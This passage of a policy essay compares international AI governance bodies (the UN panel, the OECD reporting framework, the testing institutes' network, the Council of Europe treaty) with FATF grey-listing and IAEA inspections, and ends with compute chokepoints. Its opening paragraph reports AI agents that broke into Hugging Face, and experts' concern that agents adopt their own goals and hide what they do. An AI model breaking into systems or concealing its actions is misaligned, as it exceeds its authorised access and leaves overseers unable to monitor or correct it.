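The UN panel has come closest to a public finding about a company. On 21 September 2026 it published its first brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to the UN announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the experts concluded that basic security practices had been overlooked, but they worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The announcement contained no demands of OpenAI.

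The panel's mandate explains this. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it synthesises existing research on non-military AI in reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution gives it no power to investigate or to ask a company for documents, so it could probably not have written the brief if OpenAI and others had not disclosed the attack. The American transport safety board, by contrast, investigates accidents itself.

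The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, also declined to recommend policies in the first report in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Their concern is reasonable. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. If the panel told OpenAI what to do, it would quickly have to defend itself against the US government.

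The United States objects to the UN panel. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reported. America's allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no procedure for dealing with a company that ignores what governments say there. The United States attended the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, but only at working level. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs acknowledged in their September summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The next session is due in New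 York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs have to find "common understandings" on priorities before a UN review that September, when the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

### Reports that nobody verifies

The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. In February 2025, the OECD launched a framework through which companies report how they follow the code. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

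The OECD lists another 35 reports from October and November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Cohere reported for the first time in 2026. Google took part in the first round, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Meta and xAI have never filed a report. Companies don't have to explain why they didn't report, so the list doesn't show whether the absent ones refused.

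Meta and xAI are missing from the list, though their location does not exclude them, since they are American, like OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing, but Chinese companies may not qualify, because only organisations in certain countries are eligible. Amazon and the French developer Mistral publicly pledged to report when the OECD (2026) relaunched the framework in May. Neither had a new report on the list by the end of November, but companies can report at any time, so both may still do so.

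According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD may remove a company from a web page of participants if the company stops reporting, gives false information or acts inconsistently with its report. It cannot remove a company that never joined, and it would have to rely on someone else to discover false information or inconsistent conduct.

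The G7 has shown little interest in pressing the absentees. At their June 2026 summit the leaders had lunch with AI executives, including some from Meta, but Tanner and colleagues note that their final texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

### A network without shared access

The institutes' network has more technical skill than the other arrangements. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government. It completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026.

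Members have also tested models together. According to the Singapore AISI, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama-3.1 405B in late 2024. Meta had published that model's weights, so the institutes did not need its permission. A later exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant. The United States may have been absent because of resources or priorities rather than a refusal.

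The network does not negotiate access to unreleased models for its members, so each deals with developers alone. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes Britain's institute as relying on developers' goodwill, and most other members are in the same position. Britain coordinates the network and the United States is a member, but this did not protect Britain from being blocked by the White House's request in September 2026.

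A joint request from ten members would be harder to refuse than ten separate ones, particularly if the EU's AI Office could follow it with a legal demand. But such a request needs American support, or at least indifference, and the network has so far worked only on methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes guidance and articles in which members discuss what to publish and how to spend limited time, but not what to do when a developer refuses.

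### A treaty that leaves companies to its members

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written the only binding treaty among these bodies. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States have signed it, but by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, in May, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

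Even if it were in force, the treaty would not bind a developer. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and each party decides how to deal with other private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to those companies, and Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act and other existing laws, so the treaty adds almost nothing for a developer selling in Europe. Its monitoring is also aimed at governments, which will have to report to a conference of the parties on what they have done.

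The Council of Europe deals with companies directly by agreement. In 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in AI (Council of Europe, 2026).

### How a list of countries moves money

Two older bodies also started with little power over states, but their findings have sometimes been very costly for those states. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes the international standard against money laundering and terrorist financing. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations. No treaty makes the recommendations binding, and the FATF cannot fine anyone.

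The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies on inspection and publicity. Assessors from other countries visit a country, rate it on each recommendation and on how well its system works in practice, and publish the ratings. A country that does badly normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, its government agrees to a plan with deadlines and the FATF adds it to a public list of places under increased monitoring, the "grey list". It comes off after assessors visit again and confirm the changes. A country that does not fix serious failings can end up on the "black list", where Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea in October 2022.

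The FATF does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to grey-listed countries, but many do because their own supervisors punish them for handling dirty money. HSBC, for example, agreed in 2012 to pay American authorities $1.9 billion after Mexican drug cartels laundered money through it. A bank that earns little in a small listed country may find it cheapest to stop doing business there. The EU requires banks to make extra checks on customers from countries on its own list, which largely follows the FATF's.

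In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated how grey-listing affected capital flows to 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They used machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for, then compared flows when countries were on the grey list and when they were not. Listing reduced the capital coming into a country by about 7.6% of its GDP on average. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell.

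That is a very large effect for a list with no legal force, and the estimate may be too high. Countries get listed when their institutions are weak, and investors may be leaving for the same reason. The method can only adjust for influences that appear in the data. Some earlier studies of blacklisting found little effect on capital flows. But even a third of the estimated effect would matter to a finance minister. The study doesn't measure how often countries change their behaviour because of listing. Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, passed a series of laws to complete the FATF's plan.

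Like the AI bodies, the FATF has no direct power over the companies whose conduct it wants to change, which are mostly banks. It reaches them through governments, which license banks and can revoke those licences. It has been gentler with the strongest country, the United States, which has never been on the grey list even though the FATF's 2016 assessment gave its rules on who really owns a company the lowest possible rating.

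### Nuclear findings and the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Inspectors report any breach to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, which can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw technical help and suspend the state's membership.

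North Korea's case shows how little may follow when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports a state to the Security Council. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's declared plutonium production did not match their measurements. North Korea refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites and announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council on 1 April. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider, with China abstaining, and imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and the Board reported it again in February 2003. The Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

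A similar finding had much heavier consequences for Iran. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council the following February. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and imposed sanctions in December 2006 when Iran didn't. The heaviest pressure came later from individual governments. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, and SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, disconnected many Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. In 2015 it accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

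Favourable findings by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also needed support from governments. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it, and Iran then broke the agreement's limits one by one. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, though it had been preparing the attack for much longer, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency a few weeks later.

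The inspectors did good work in both Iran and North Korea. Iran, however, sold oil to countries that were prepared to stop buying it, while North Korea had little trade to lose and China protected it.

### Checking the conditions for AI

Findings by these two bodies had an effect when the standard was clear, the verdict was public and someone with leverage was ready to act on it. In 1993, North Korea faced a clear standard and a public verdict, but nobody acted on the verdict.

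AI has no standard as clear as a quantity of plutonium. The Hiroshima code asks developers to take eleven kinds of action, and companies describe in their own words how they do so. But many of the FATF's standards are just as qualitative. For instance, a country must have "effective" supervision of its banks, and assessors rate this using a published method that they apply to every country. A comparable method for AI developers looks feasible, even while the science of testing is immature. The EU's code of practice is perhaps the best starting point, though only the EU uses it.

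Companies' own standards are a poor substitute for binding rules because the companies can rewrite them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger levels.

The institute's reviewers publicly grade AI developers. In the July 2026 edition, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Anthropic again came first with a C+. These grades commit no one outside the institute, whereas a FATF listing carries more weight because governments, including some friendly to the listed country, adopt it together. No comparable international body rates AI developers. The UN panel has the standing to do so, but a rating would be hard to reconcile with its non-prescriptive mandate, and the United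 States would presumably object.

Adverse findings about an AI developer generally give nobody else a reason to act. A bank avoids listed countries because it fears its own supervisor, but no supervisor will fine a cloud provider for renting computers to a developer that failed the institute's index, or a hospital for buying that developer's model. The EU's AI Act provides one way to prompt action. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk, and the office can then use its legal powers to examine the model. The scientists cannot give orders, but a developer has good reason to take their opinion seriously. The UN panel's brief on OpenAI went to governments in general and did not automatically trigger any action.

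### Whether software has chokepoints

Sceptics reply that the comparison fails because money and nuclear material pass through places that governments control. A country that wants to trade needs banks, and most banks need access to dollars. Uranium is scarce, detectable and hard to enrich without a large plant. Software can be copied at almost no cost, and listing a developer would not recall weights that had already been published. Sceptics add that the FATF's list hurts a whole economy, which gives a government a strong reason to fix the problem, while a bad verdict on one developer would do much less damage to the United States.

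The other side points out that training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count and track. Nvidia designs most of these chips, a single Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and that company relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. Developers without enough data centres of their own rent computing power from a few cloud companies, which could play the part that banks play for the FATF. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers should verify the identity of foreign customers, an idea borrowed from banking. The third lever is access to a big market, and the EU can already withdraw a model from its own.

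These chokepoints can limit who trains the next large model and how many people a company can serve, but they don't stop someone from running a model they have already downloaded if it needs only a modest number of chips. American export controls have restricted China's supply of advanced chips since 2022, but DeepSeek still built models good enough to compete worldwide.

Whether an international body could enforce a verdict by restricting chips or cloud computing depends mainly on which country controls them. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The most important chip designer and the biggest cloud companies are also American. A verdict backed by restrictions on chips could therefore badly hurt a developer in a third country, but it would be almost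 useless against an American one unless Washington agreed with it. Other governments are more worried about losing American supplies than inclined to threaten American companies. After Washington's hold on Fable 5 in June, many of the countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, want reassurance that they will keep access to American models.

China is building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese developers may well treat it as the legitimate body and dismiss the others as foreign, and American developers can do the reverse. The Chinese and American governments have also begun to talk directly. AI was a subject of President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A standard agreed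 by the two countries would strengthen international findings more than a wider membership would, because together they could deny a developer most of the computing power it needs. For now, a body that wants consequences for a refusal has to rely mainly on the EU and other large markets, where a developer can lose customers but not its chips.
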